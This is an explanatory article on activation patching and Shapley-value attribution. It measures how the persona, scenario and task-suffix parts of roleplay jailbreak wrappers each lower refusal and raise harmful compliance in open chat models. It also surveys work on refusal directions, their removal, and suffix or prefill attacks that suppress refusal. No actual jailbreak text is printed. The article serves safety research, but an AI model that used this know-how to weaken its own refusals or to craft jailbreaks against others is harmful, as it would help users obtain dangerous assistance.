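# Activation patching to measure how persona, scenario and task each contribute to a jailbreak

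## Background: refusal, roleplay jailbreaks and activation patching

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal states of a neural network influence its output. An experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies some values computed in one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. Researchers have used it to study how language models recall facts and, more recently, why chat models refuse some requests.

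A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. In a roleplay jailbreak, the harmful request stays plainly visible, and the ordinary prose around it gets the model to answer it. This prose, called the wrapper, gives the model a persona, places the request in a scenario and adds instructions about the task. Refusing all roleplay would be a crude defence, because developers train some models to play roles and most uses of that ability are harmless. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) studied which part of the wrapper makes a model answer a request it refuses when asked plainly, and how that part acts inside the model.

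### The parts of a transformer that matter here

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers called blocks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 blocks. Each block computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. The running total for each token is its residual stream.

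A block has two modules. The attention module moves information between token positions, and it consists of parallel units called attention heads, each with its own pattern of which positions to draw on. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward part) then transforms each token's vector separately. Leaving out positional information and normalisation, the update for the token at position $i$ in block $l$ is

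$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

After the last block, the model converts the final vector at position $i$ into a score for every possible next token.

The subscript $1{:}i$ means that attention at position $i$ can draw only on positions 1 to $i$, so a token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it. If someone adds a paragraph of instructions after a request without changing the request or anything before it, the states of the request's tokens stay exactly the same. Chowdhury and colleagues caution that this affects how to interpret their own measurements. When a suffix leaves the internal trace of a harmful request intact, part of that result follows from the architecture.

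Chat models also never see a user's message bare. A chat template surrounds it with marker tokens that open the user's turn, close it, and open the assistant's turn. The markers that introduce the answer are the assistant-start tokens. There are three of them in Gemma-2, four in Llama-3.1 and seven in Qwen3 with its reasoning mode off, where the template supplies an empty reasoning section. They come last in the prompt, so their states can draw on everything before them, and the model predicts the first token of its answer from the last one. Anything in a wrapper that changes how the answer begins must therefore change the state of that token. (Later words of the answer can draw on the request and the wrapper directly.)

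### How activation patching works

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure by asking how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

1. Choose two prompts that match except in the respect under study. Here they are "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Choose which activations to copy, for example the output of the MLP in one block.
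3. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save those activations. This is the donor run.
4. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the chosen activations with the saved ones and let all later computation proceed normally. This is the recipient run.
5. Compare the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" with those from the unpatched runs. The patched result usually falls somewhere between the two.
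6. Repeat for the other places of interest, for example the MLP in every block.

If copying one MLP output moves the answer towards Paris, that output contains information about which landmark the prompt named, and later computation uses it. A null result is weaker evidence that the output doesn't matter, because another part of the model may compensate for the change.

A patch traces only the difference between the two prompts, so the result depends on which donor the experimenter chooses. The Louvre prompt changes the landmark but keeps the language and the type of question the same. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would find where the model represents language. Patching between a prompt that asks for the Colosseum's city and one that asks for its country would find what determines which attribute the model recalls.

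This is the main advantage of patching over ablation, which usually sets activations to zero. The activations for a short sentence hold many facts at once, such as that it is in English, that it concerns a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing destroys all of them, so a change in the output could come from the loss of any one. It can also put the network in a state that no real input would produce. Activations copied from a similar prompt tend to stay closer to what the model normally computes, though the combination is still artificial.

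Patching also differs from reading activations with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from the model's internal state. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, under an attack in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer. A monitor that read the model's internal harm signal caught every attacked harmful prompt and raised no false alarms. Adding the same signal to the model's states was much less selective. The best settings restored refusal on 71–83% of harmful prompts but also caused refusal of 40–50% of harmless ones.

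Activation patching goes by several names. Vig and colleagues (2020) brought causal mediation analysis to language models in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*. Meng and colleagues (2022) used a variant called causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They added random noise to a prompt's embeddings, rather than writing a second prompt, then restored the clean activations one location at a time to see which of them brought back the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda note that this noise-based version has since become less popular, partly because the corruption can fail, since the model may still give the correct completion with slightly less noise. They recommend using a second real prompt. In a roleplay study, this can be the same request with part of the roleplay wrapper removed.

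### What earlier work found about refusal

In *Refusal mechanisms*, an early application of activation patching to refusal, Arditi and Obeso (2023) experimented on Llama-2-7b-chat. They wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions that differed only in the object to be made, and copied activations from harmful runs into harmless ones. Some of the effects were unsurprising, since copying early states at the object's position amounts to swapping the object, and copying late states at the last position amounts to swapping the output. The interesting effect came from patching the early and middle layers at a template token just after the instruction, which made the model refuse to explain how to make a pie while still mentioning pie in its refusal.

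Arditi and Obeso traced much of this to six attention heads. Patching only these heads produced a hedged, half-refusing answer, and doubling their contribution produced an outright refusal. In reply to a reader's question about the reverse experiment, they reported that the model still refused a harmful prompt when they ablated the six heads or replaced their outputs with those from a harmless run. The heads were therefore sufficient for refusal but not necessary, so the model must have had other ways to produce it.

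Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, moved from heads to directions in the residual stream. At a given block and template token, they averaged the model's states over 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

They computed this vector at many blocks and tokens and kept the most effective one for each model. Adding it to the states on harmless instructions made models refuse them. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous. Removing the component along the vector on harmful instructions made models comply with them. The result held in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The word "mediates" in the paper's title refers to this two-way control over behaviour.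 Arditi and colleagues call "refusal direction" a functional description and allow that the vector might represent harm or danger, or have no simple meaning.

The same paper has a smaller result relevant to wrappers. In one small model, a meaningless string appended to a harmful request suppressed the refusal direction at the last token. The eight heads that normally contributed most to that direction attended less to the request and more to the string. The result covers only one model and one string, and a roleplay wrapper, unlike the string, is readable prose. Still, it shows how text after a request can weaken refusal without changing the model's activations at the request's tokens.

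Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, asked whether a model represents harmfulness and refusal with the same signal. The two are hard to tell apart because models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so Zhao and colleagues examined the model's internal states when it accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones. At the last token of the request, the states grouped by harmfulness, with accepted harmful requests near other harmful ones. At the last token of the template, just before the answer begins, they grouped by the coming response, with accepted harmful requests near other accepted ones. Directions extracted at the two positions were nearly unrelated in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0).

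Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so that test cannot separate them. Zhao and colleagues therefore devised a task in which the two should have different effects. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake, asked whether this could cause harm, and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". Without any direction added, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the model now classed the cake as harmful, while adding the refusal direction left the answer at "No".

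A reader of the LessWrong post on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that "No" is an answer to the question, whereas a real refusal would mean declining to answer. The reply largely accepted this point. The refusal direction may work shallowly, by making words that express refusal more likely. The objection leaves the evidence for two separate signals intact, but it weakens the idea that one of them encodes a decision to decline.

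The separation between the harmfulness and refusal signals suggests that a jailbreak could either stop the model from registering harm or leave the harm registered and weaken the refusal that normally follows. *HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) found both when it measured the two signals before generation for three types of successful attack. Persona framing, the type closest to a roleplay wrapper, left the harmfulness signal in place and suppressed refusal. Rewriting the request did roughly the reverse, and hiding it in code suppressed both signals.

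These measurements alone do not show that losing the refusal signal caused the models to comply. Chua and colleagues also fine-tuned models so that the two signals rise together, which cut average attack success on Llama-3.1-8B by a factor of 4.67. This is encouraging, but the same training included explicit refusals as targets, which could account for some or all of the drop.

Later work found more than one refusal direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. They also found that removing one of two perpendicular directions could still weaken the other in later layers. Several independent refusal directions remained under a stricter test, which requires that removing one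 direction leave the other's expression unchanged at every layer.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, which covered safety refusals, refusals of requests beyond the model's abilities, and other kinds. The cosine similarity between directions was typically only 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any of them gave almost the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Removing the safety direction sharply reduced safety refusals, but the model still refused 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities.

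Many different changes to a model's activations will produce refusal, so a change that restores refusal does not necessarily undo what the jailbreak did. An edit meant to explain a jailbreak must therefore come from the difference in activations between prompts with and without the text in question.

### The roleplay study and its two attributions

Chowdhury and colleagues built their study around such differences and ran it on four open, instruction-tuned models (Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B). Patching needs access to activations, which rules out models available only through a company's interface. The researchers took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, both public safety benchmarks. For each harmful request, they wrote a benign one with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. They also wrote four wrappers, with academic, military,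 historical and red-team settings (a red-team exercise is an authorised one in which defenders simulate an attack).

Every wrapper divides into the same three components:

- The persona (P) is the role and assignment that come before the request.
- The scenario (S) is the framing that introduces the request as part of a situation.
- The task suffix (U) is the task, rules and output instructions that follow the request, in ordinary language.

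Across the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of plain requests. With the wrappers, the refusal rate fell to between 0 and 10.4%, averaged over the four wrappers. This comparison doesn't show which piece of text caused the drop, because the wrapped prompts add all three components at once. They also omit a short system message that accompanied the plain requests in every model except Gemma, whose template does not accept one.

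Chowdhury and colleagues next separated the wrappers into their three components and ran each request in all eight possible constructions, keeping the system message the same throughout. They then edited the states at the assistant-start tokens, either by copying in states from a matched run or by adding an average difference between two constructions. These edits tested what they call the safety relay, a proposed link through which the model's internal distinction between harmful and benign requests influences whether it refuses. The behavioural comparisons cover all four models and all four wrappers, but the search for individual heads and MLPs covers only Llama-3.1-8B with the red-team wrapper on AdvBench.

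Researchers can attribute a model's compliance to the text of the prompt or to the model's internal states, and the two claims need different evidence. To show that the scenario made the model comply, they compare its responses to a prompt with and without the scenario. To show that certain states at the assistant-start tokens made it comply, they change those states and leave the prompt alone. The first comparison does not establish the internal cause, because the same scenario could work by hiding the harm in a request or by weakening the refusal that normally follows, and the response rates would be the same either way.

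The internal attribution depends on the textual one because patching can only detect differences between two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching a prompt about the country Angela Merkel leads with activations from one about Joe Biden. The patch can find what distinguishes the two politicians, but not what makes the model answer with the name of a country, since both runs share that. A patch from a plain run into a fully wrapped run mixes the effects of persona, scenario and suffix, so even locating the effect precisely won't show which of them caused it. If both runs contain the persona and the suffix and only one contains the scenario, the patch traces the scenario's contribution in the presence of the other two.

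The behavioural comparison also shows whether there is a change in behaviour to trace. If adding the scenario doesn't change the responses, a patch between the runs with and without it may still change the output, but there is no difference in behaviour to explain. Because a component's effect can depend on which others are present, the comparison has to use the same surrounding text as the patch.

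## Splitting the prompt and measuring what each part does

Researchers can measure what the scenario contributes to a three-component wrapper in four ways, by adding the scenario to a prompt that contains only the persona, only the task suffix, both or neither. The results can differ a lot. In the roleplay study, adding the scenario raised the rate of harmful answers by 5 percentage points in one comparison and by 39 in another.

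### Cutting the wrapper into fixed segments

Chowdhury and colleagues wrote each wrapper as a series of labelled segments and grouped the segments into persona, scenario and task suffix. Everything before the scenario counts as persona, and the quotation marks around the request belong to the scenario.

A component is therefore a stretch of text with a fixed start and end, and its content may overlap with neighbouring components. For example, the suffix in the red-team wrapper also contains language about simulation, so deleting the scenario leaves some of the fictional framing in place.

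Removing a component means deleting its text and formatting while leaving the request, and the wording and order of the remaining text, unchanged. A suffix can then read oddly without the scenario it was written to follow, but rewording it would add other differences between the prompts, and it would be unclear which difference mattered.

### Eight constructions and twelve additions

Each component is either in the prompt or out of it, so three components give $2^3 = 8$ constructions: the plain request, P, S, U, PS, PU, SU and the full wrapper, PSU. An addition is a pair of constructions that differ in exactly one component. For example, U → SU adds the scenario to a prompt that already has the suffix. Each component can be added to any of the four combinations of the other two, which makes twelve additions.

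Chowdhury and colleagues ran all eight constructions on 257 requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench, with four wrappers and four models, for a total of 58,496 combinations. The plain request was the baseline for all four wrappers.

The outcome here is harmful compliance (HC), meaning a response that gives concrete help towards the harmful goal. Chowdhury and colleagues scored it separately from refusal, because a model can stop refusing without giving any real help. For Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, they report these averages, with equal weight for each model, benchmark and wrapper:

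| Construction | Plain | P | S | U | PS | PU | SU | PSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC (%) | 13.9 | 17.7 | 19.3 | 26.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 65.8 | 80.2 |

Each of the twelve additions is one average minus another. The figures below are the published ones, which sometimes differ by 0.1 from the difference between the rounded averages.

| Component added | To the plain request | To a prompt with one other component | To a prompt with both others |
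|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | +3.7 | +31.2 (with S), +24.5 (with U) | +14.4 |
| Scenario | +5.4 | +32.9 (with P), +39.4 (with U) | +29.3 |
| Task suffix | +12.5 | +33.3 (with P), +46.5 (with S) | +29.7 |

No component has much effect by itself. Adding one to the request raises the share of harmful responses by 4 to 13 percentage points, adding a second raises it by another 25 to 47, and adding the third raises it by another 14 to 30. At least half of the responses are harmful with any two components, compared with not much more than a quarter with any single one.

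Across the three models, the full wrapper raises HC by about 87 points on AdvBench but only about 45 on HarmBench. Part of the gap comes from the higher baseline on HarmBench, where the models already gave harmful help on 14.5–35.4% of plain requests, compared with less than 5% on AdvBench. The wrapper also worked less well on HarmBench. A component's average contribution in points therefore depends on the mix of requests as well as on the component's text.

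### What a single comparison misses

The least compute-intensive way to measure what a part does is to remove it from the full prompt and see what changes. This is called leave-one-out attribution, and it is used widely enough that researchers are working to reduce the compute it needs. Computing it directly for every token of a long prompt takes one model run per token. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates all the values with fewer runs, provided the model's output satisfies a stability condition.

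For a roleplay wrapper, leave-one-out needs only three constructions besides the full one. It gives 14.4 points for the persona, 29.3 for the scenario and 29.7 for the suffix. On this test alone, the scenario and suffix appear to matter about equally, and the persona about half as much.

The opposite test adds one part at a time to the plain request. The persona raises HC by 3.7 points, the scenario by 5.4 and the suffix by 12.5. In this test, the persona and the scenario seem to have almost no effect, and the suffix appears more than twice as important as the scenario. The full wrapper raises HC by 66 points, but these three effects sum to about 22, while the leave-one-out effects sum to about 73.

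Two extreme cases show how each test can fail. *TracLLM* (2025), a paper on attribution in long prompts, describes them as games. In an existence game, any one of several passages is enough to produce the answer. If passages are added one at a time, the first gets all the credit and later ones get none. Leave-one-out gives every passage a score of zero, because the remaining passages still produce the answer. In a unanimity game, the answer appears only when all the passages are present, so the last one added gets all the credit and adding any one alone has no effect.

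Real prompts often contain repetition that makes leave-one-out fail. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reproduces this by duplicating instructions, since templates and agent frameworks often repeat theirs. The copies need not be exact. *ModelLens* (2026), a non-safety study of choosing a model for a task, found that a model's name and its written description each helped considerably alone, but together they helped less than the sum of their separate gains. Both identify the model, and leave-one-out did not reveal this overlap.

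The roleplay wrappers show some of both patterns. Each component has little effect alone, as in a unanimity game, but once two are present, there is less left for the third to add, as in an existence game. Neither simple test uses SU except to compare it with PSU, so neither shows on its own that scenario and suffix together, without a persona, produce about 52 of the 66 points. Seeing that requires comparing SU with the plain request.

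### Interactions

An interaction is the amount by which one component's effect changes when another component is present. Writing $H$ for the HC rate and $\varnothing$ for the plain request, the interaction between scenario and suffix without the persona is

$$I_{SU} = \big[H(SU) - H(U)\big] - \big[H(S) - H(\varnothing)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the scenario when the suffix is there, and the second is its effect when the suffix is not. From the three-model averages,

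$$I_{SU} = (65.8 - 26.4) - (19.3 - 13.9) = 39.4 - 5.4 = +34.0 \text{ points}.$$

The interaction between scenario and suffix is a property of the pair, because swapping their roles gives the same number. It is zero if their effects simply add up, positive if their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects, and negative if it is smaller.

The same calculation with the persona present throughout gives

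$$\big[H(PSU) - H(PU)\big] - \big[H(PS) - H(P)\big] = 29.3 - 32.8 = -3.5 \text{ points}.$$

The scenario's effect depends heavily on the suffix only when there is no persona. The persona already raises that effect from 5 points to 33, and the suffix cannot raise it further.

Chowdhury and colleagues report both interactions for all four models, now including Qwen3-14B. The interaction is +35.0 points without the persona (95% interval 32.9 to 37.0) and −9.2 points with it (95% interval −11.4 to −6.9). They resampled the requests 5,000 times to get the intervals, so the intervals show how much the figures might change with other requests of the same kind. They don't cover other wrappers or models, or mistakes by the automated judge, whose uncertain labels alone could reverse the sign of either interaction.

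The change from −3.5 to −9.2 comes from a single model, Qwen3, whose interaction must be roughly −26 points to move the average that far. Qwen3's HC also had the least room to rise, since it was already 97.3% on AdvBench and 86.0% on HarmBench under the full wrapper. When two components already bring a model close to 100%, a third cannot add much, whatever its content.

More generally, the percentage of harmful answers can show interactions between components even when their effects on the model simply add. Suppose that each component pushes the model towards compliance by a fixed amount, and that a request gets a harmful answer once the total push passes a threshold, which differs between requests. The first component added would then produce harmful answers to few requests, the second to many more, and the third only to the few with the highest thresholds.

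One way to examine this is to use odds, here the ratio of harmful responses to all others, instead of percentages. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024), a study of how prompt wording affects a model's choice between two products, uses the logarithm of the odds because probabilities near 0 or 1 compress large changes. In the three-model averages, adding the scenario to the plain request multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by about 1.5, and adding it to the suffix multiplies them by about 5.4. With the persona present, adding the scenario multiplies the odds by 4.7 without the suffix and 3.9 with it. The positive interaction therefore remains when measured in odds, but the negative one becomes small. This is only a rough check, because it uses averages over models and benchmarks with very different starting rates. It still suggests placing more confidence in the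 finding that scenario and suffix reinforce each other than in the finding that they interfere with each other when a persona is present.

Interactions also explain why the leave-one-out effects add up to 73 points, close to the true total of 66. The pairwise interactions, each measured without the remaining component, are 34 points for scenario and suffix, 27 for persona and scenario, and 21 for persona and suffix. Adding the persona changes the interaction between scenario and suffix by about −37 points, which is the three-way interaction. The sum of the leave-one-out effects counts each pairwise interaction twice and the three-way interaction three times. The resulting errors are large but happen to nearly cancel in these data, so a sum close to the total does not show that the components act independently.

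A similar pattern appears when the components are parts of the request itself. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open models a tool for fetching web pages and sent them harmful requests that supplied a link. They varied three parts of each request: the harmful topic, the operation requested and a phrase that made the request more specific. Adding the specific phrase lowered the rate of tool calls by 3 percentage points (from 86.3% to 83.3%) when the other two parts were neutral, and by 17.5 points (from 66.3% to 48.8%) when both were harmful.

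### Dividing the total with Shapley values

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, gives one number for each component's contribution. It is the average change in HC when that component is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the components one at a time to build the full wrapper. These orders apply only to the calculation, and the text of the prompt always keeps its usual sequence.

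Three components can join in six orders. The persona comes first in two of them and last in two. It comes second once after the scenario and once after the suffix. Its value is therefore

$$\phi_P = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[H(P) - H(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{6}\big[H(PS) - H(S)\big] + \tfrac{1}{6}\big[H(PU) - H(U)\big] + \tfrac{1}{3}\big[H(PSU) - H(SU)\big].$$

Chowdhury and colleagues report no Shapley values, so what follows is new arithmetic on their three-model averages. For the persona,

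$$\phi_P = \tfrac{1}{3}(3.7) + \tfrac{1}{6}(31.2) + \tfrac{1}{6}(24.5) + \tfrac{1}{3}(14.4) \approx 15.3 \text{ points}.$$

The same formula gives 23.6 points for the scenario and 27.4 for the suffix.

| Component | Added to the plain request | Shapley value | Removed from the full wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 3.7 | 15.3 | 14.4 |
| Scenario | 5.4 | 23.6 | 29.3 |
| Task suffix | 12.5 | 27.4 | 29.7 |
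| Sum | 21.6 | 66.3 | 73.4 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the actual rise in HC. By these values, the persona accounts for 23% of the rise, the scenario for 36% and the suffix for 41%.

The persona's share of 15.3 points is an average, and adding the persona contributes anything from 4 to 31 points depending on what else is in the prompt. An average can also hide effects in opposite directions. Mohammadi found that a formatting change in a question about flights had a Shapley value close to zero (−0.08 in log-odds), even though it moved the model's answer by 0.38 when made alone and by the same amount in the opposite direction when made after nine other edits. A near-zero share can therefore mean that a part does nothing, or that it does opposite things in different contexts. Mohammadi addresses this by reporting each share next to the effect of adding the part alone and the effect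 of removing it from the complete prompt, as in the table above. With only three components, it is also practical to list the effects of all twelve possible additions.

Nor is this the only reasonable division. Mohammadi lists the conditions that single out the Shapley value:

- The shares sum to the total.
- Two parts that add the same amount to every combination get equal shares.
- A part that never changes the outcome gets nothing.
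- The shares from two games add when the games are added together.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies these conditions, but the conditions are about fair accounting and don't follow from anything the model does. For example, the 34 points of interaction between scenario and suffix appear only when both components are present, and the Shapley value gives 17 to each. The model's responses can't confirm or refute this equal split, because no prompt isolates either component's share of the interaction.

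Other summaries weight the same twelve additions differently. Nawal and colleagues calculated main effects, which give equal weight to a component's four additions instead of extra weight to the first and last. In the roleplay data, this would give the persona about 18 points, the scenario 27 and the suffix 31. The ranking is the same, but the numbers add up to 76, so they are not shares of the 66-point rise.

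The shares also depend on how the experimenter divides the prompt. If scenario and suffix are treated as one component and the persona is kept separate, the persona can be added in only two ways, worth 3.7 and 14.4 points. Its Shapley value then falls from 15 to 9, although its text and the model's responses haven't changed. Regrouping had a larger effect in Mohammadi's product experiments. When every word was a separate part, the prices and other product details received a median of 19.1% of the credit for one model's answers. Their share rose to 64.7% when all the remaining words were grouped into a single part.

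The individual additions are more useful than the Shapley shares for planning a patch. A patch that removes the scenario's internal effect from an SU prompt can be compared with the behavioural effect of adding the scenario to U, which is 39.4 points. The scenario's Shapley value, 23.6 points, would match its effect in a particular prompt only by coincidence.

### What it means to take a component out

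All these numbers come from comparing prompts with and without a component, but there is more than one way to remove a component. Chowdhury and colleagues deleted the text. Nawal and colleagues replaced the harmful topic and the requested operation with neutral phrases, and deleted only the phrase that made the request specific. Replacement suits the topic and operation because deleting either would leave hardly any request, whereas a persona can be deleted without breaking the sentence that follows it.

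Deleting part of a prompt can produce an input unlike those the model normally receives, so the response may reflect the input's unfamiliarity as well as the missing content. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reviews the remedies for this bias. One can insert a neutral value, average over many plausible replacements, or have a second model write a realistic substitute. These replacements can introduce artefacts of their own.

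Replacing a persona with a bland one may not be neutral, as Mohammadi's results show. In one of the flight questions, Gemma 4 12B chose the cheaper flight with a probability of 0.915. The probability fell to 0.562 after Mohammadi added a single sentence telling the model that it was a consumer, with no mention of the person's tastes or budget. A roleplay study that replaced its personas with such a sentence would measure how much more a particular role does than a generic one. Comparing against a prompt with no persona would instead measure what the persona adds. Where possible, it would be useful to run both comparisons, because a large difference between them would show that having any persona matters, apart from which one it is.

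Prompt length is a related problem. Every component makes the prompt longer, and none of the eight constructions replaces missing text with filler of the same length, so some of the apparent effect of a scenario could come from having more text around the request. In the same flight question without a persona, adding just five blank lines lowered Gemma's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.593. Length can't explain the whole effect in the roleplay study, because then the components would not need to be instructions at all, but the constructions don't show how much of it length explains. A control with harmless text of equal length would help, preferably in several versions, since any one filler might have an effect of its own.

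The order of the text is also fixed, with the persona and scenario before the request and the suffix after it. This is right for measuring the wrappers as written, but it ties each component to a position. The suffix's larger effect might come from its content or from being the last text before the model's answer. Separating these explanations would require moving the suffix's instructions in front of the request and repeating the comparisons.

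Finally, a segment may contain several ideas. The study's persona component includes both a role and an assignment, so its 15 points measure their combined effect, not the effect of giving the model an identity alone. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested a different kind of persona, which described people by characteristics such as race, gender and religion, and measured how often models wrongly refused harmless tasks. These personas had an effect, but the choice of model mattered most, followed by the task. There is little reason to expect the two kinds of persona to have similar effects.

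Nawal and colleagues report the same limit in their experiment. Replacing the requested operation changed its meaning, but also its vocabulary, how actionable the request was and sometimes how natural it sounded. They therefore present their main effect of 19 points as a contrast between versions of a component, not as the effect of harmful meaning alone. They also had another model check how the prompts were split. Of the 134 requests for which it gave a usable judgement, it accepted all three parts as correctly labelled in only 86. Restricting the analysis to those 86 left the main effects almost unchanged, so mislabelled parts probably did not produce the ranking. This check cannot separate the effect of meaning from that of vocabulary. That would require pairs of phrases that differ in only one of the two.

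A single word may have different effects in different sentences. Mohammadi inserted "only" before the lower price in 1,024 versions of one question, all with the same content. The word made one model more likely to choose the cheaper flight in 347 versions and less likely in 429, and had no effect in the other 248. Chowdhury and colleagues used four wrappers, which gives some protection against a result that depends on one choice of words, but four is a small sample of the ways to write a scenario.

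Splitting the prompt into more components would answer some of these questions but require more constructions. Separating the role from the assignment gives four components, with 16 constructions and 32 additions. Also splitting the suffix into task, rules and answer instructions gives six components, with 64 constructions and 192 additions. Mohammadi divided a short question into 49 words and line breaks, which was too many to test every combination, and so calculated the Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, using up to 50,000 prompts per question. *ProxySPEX* (2025) needs fewer prompts when there are many parts because it assumes that only a few of the possible interactions matter. That assumption is reasonable for a long document in which most passages are irrelevant, but harder to defend for a wrapper whose few components all interact. Such a wrapper has few enough constructions to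 run them all.

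## Deciding what counts as a reversed refusal

The task suffix contributes most to the roleplay jailbreak when the score counts harmful compliance, but the scenario contributes most when the score counts lost refusals. Both rankings use the same responses and the same formula. They differ because answers that neither refuse nor help count as lost refusals but not as harmful compliance.

### Refusals lost and harmful help gained

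Chowdhury and colleagues gave each response in the eight-construction study one of three labels. Harmful compliance (HC) includes concrete help even when it is partial or follows a disclaimer. A refusal declines the request and supplies nothing harmful. The label "other" covers safe discussion of the topic, off-topic text, empty answers and fragments with too little content to be useful.

A refusal reversal is a request that the model refuses when asked plainly and does not refuse inside the wrapper, so it includes both HC and "other". The two outcomes can differ noticeably. Under the full wrapper, 95.6% of responses were not refusals, but about one in six of those gave no concrete harmful help. These are the averages for the same three models as in the HC table:

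| Construction | Plain | P | S | U | PS | PU | SU | PSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (%) | 78.0 | 73.3 | 64.0 | 64.6 | 23.6 | 40.3 | 23.7 | 4.4 |
| Other (%) | 8.1 | 9.0 | 16.7 | 9.0 | 25.8 | 8.8 | 10.5 | 15.4 |

The Shapley formula works for refusals too, with each addition now measured by the refusals it removes. For the scenario, the four additions remove 14.0, 49.7, 40.9 and 35.9 points of refusal, which gives

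$$\phi_S = \tfrac{1}{3}(14.0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(49.7) + \tfrac{1}{6}(40.9) + \tfrac{1}{3}(35.9) \approx 31.7 \text{ points}.$$

As with the HC shares, this is new arithmetic on the published averages, and rounding causes differences of 0.1.

| Component | Refusal lost | HC gained | Change in "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 18.8 | 15.3 | +3.4 |
| Scenario | 31.7 | 23.6 | +8.1 |
| Task suffix | 23.1 | 27.4 | −4.2 |
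| Sum | 73.6 | 66.3 | +7.3 |

The three labels add up to 100%, so a component's share of the lost refusals is its share of the HC gained plus its share of the change in "other". The last column therefore accounts for the change in ranking. On balance, the scenario replaces some refusals with answers that neither refuse nor give harmful help, while the suffix reduces such answers and adds harmful ones.

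PS and SU have almost the same refusal rate, but HC is about 15 points higher for SU. The scenario may give the model something to write other than a refusal, and the suffix's instructions may make what it writes more concrete. The leave-one-out results are similar. Removing either the persona or the suffix from the full wrapper raises the refusal rate by about 19 points, but removing the suffix lowers HC twice as much as removing the persona does.

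The ranking also depends on how the rubric defines refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts an answer as a refusal if it stays on topic but leaves out the harmful specifics, or if it is a vague deflection with no content. Many of the "other" responses in the roleplay study might be refusals under that rule. If all of them were, refusal lost would equal HC gained, and the suffix would lead on both. Definitions can also vary within a paper. *RefusalBench* (2026) counts non-responsive answers as refusals in its main analysis but leaves them out of a secondary one because the replacement judges failed too often.

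### Scoring only the first token

A patching study may need to score thousands of edits. Generating a 256-token answer takes up to 256 steps through the model, and a judge must then read it. The measures that need the least compute use only the model's prediction for the first token of its answer, which takes a single pass and no judge.

One such measure is the probability of a refusal opening. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes the usual method of listing the tokens that typically begin a refusal and adding up their probabilities. The list can be very short. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), the single token "I" opened most of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals and almost none of its compliant answers, which more often began with "The" or "To".

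A list of opening phrases that covers most refusals may not give a reliable score for each prompt. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) scored refusal in a small Llama model by the log-probability of "I can't", which opened about 88% of the refusals in a labelled set of 11,000 responses. But the score ranked a refused prompt above an answered one only about 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

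Probabilities also distort the size of an edit's effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a token's logit, its raw score before conversion to a probability, can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They prefer the logit difference, which here would be the logit of a refusal's opening token minus that of a compliant answer's. It can register a partial effect that doesn't yet change the model's top choice, and it ignores anything that raises both logits equally. Its main weakness is that an edit can appear to restore refusal when it has only broken the model. If all the predictions drift towards uniform, the compliant token loses its lead and the difference moves towards refusal. Checking the two logits separately helps to catch this.

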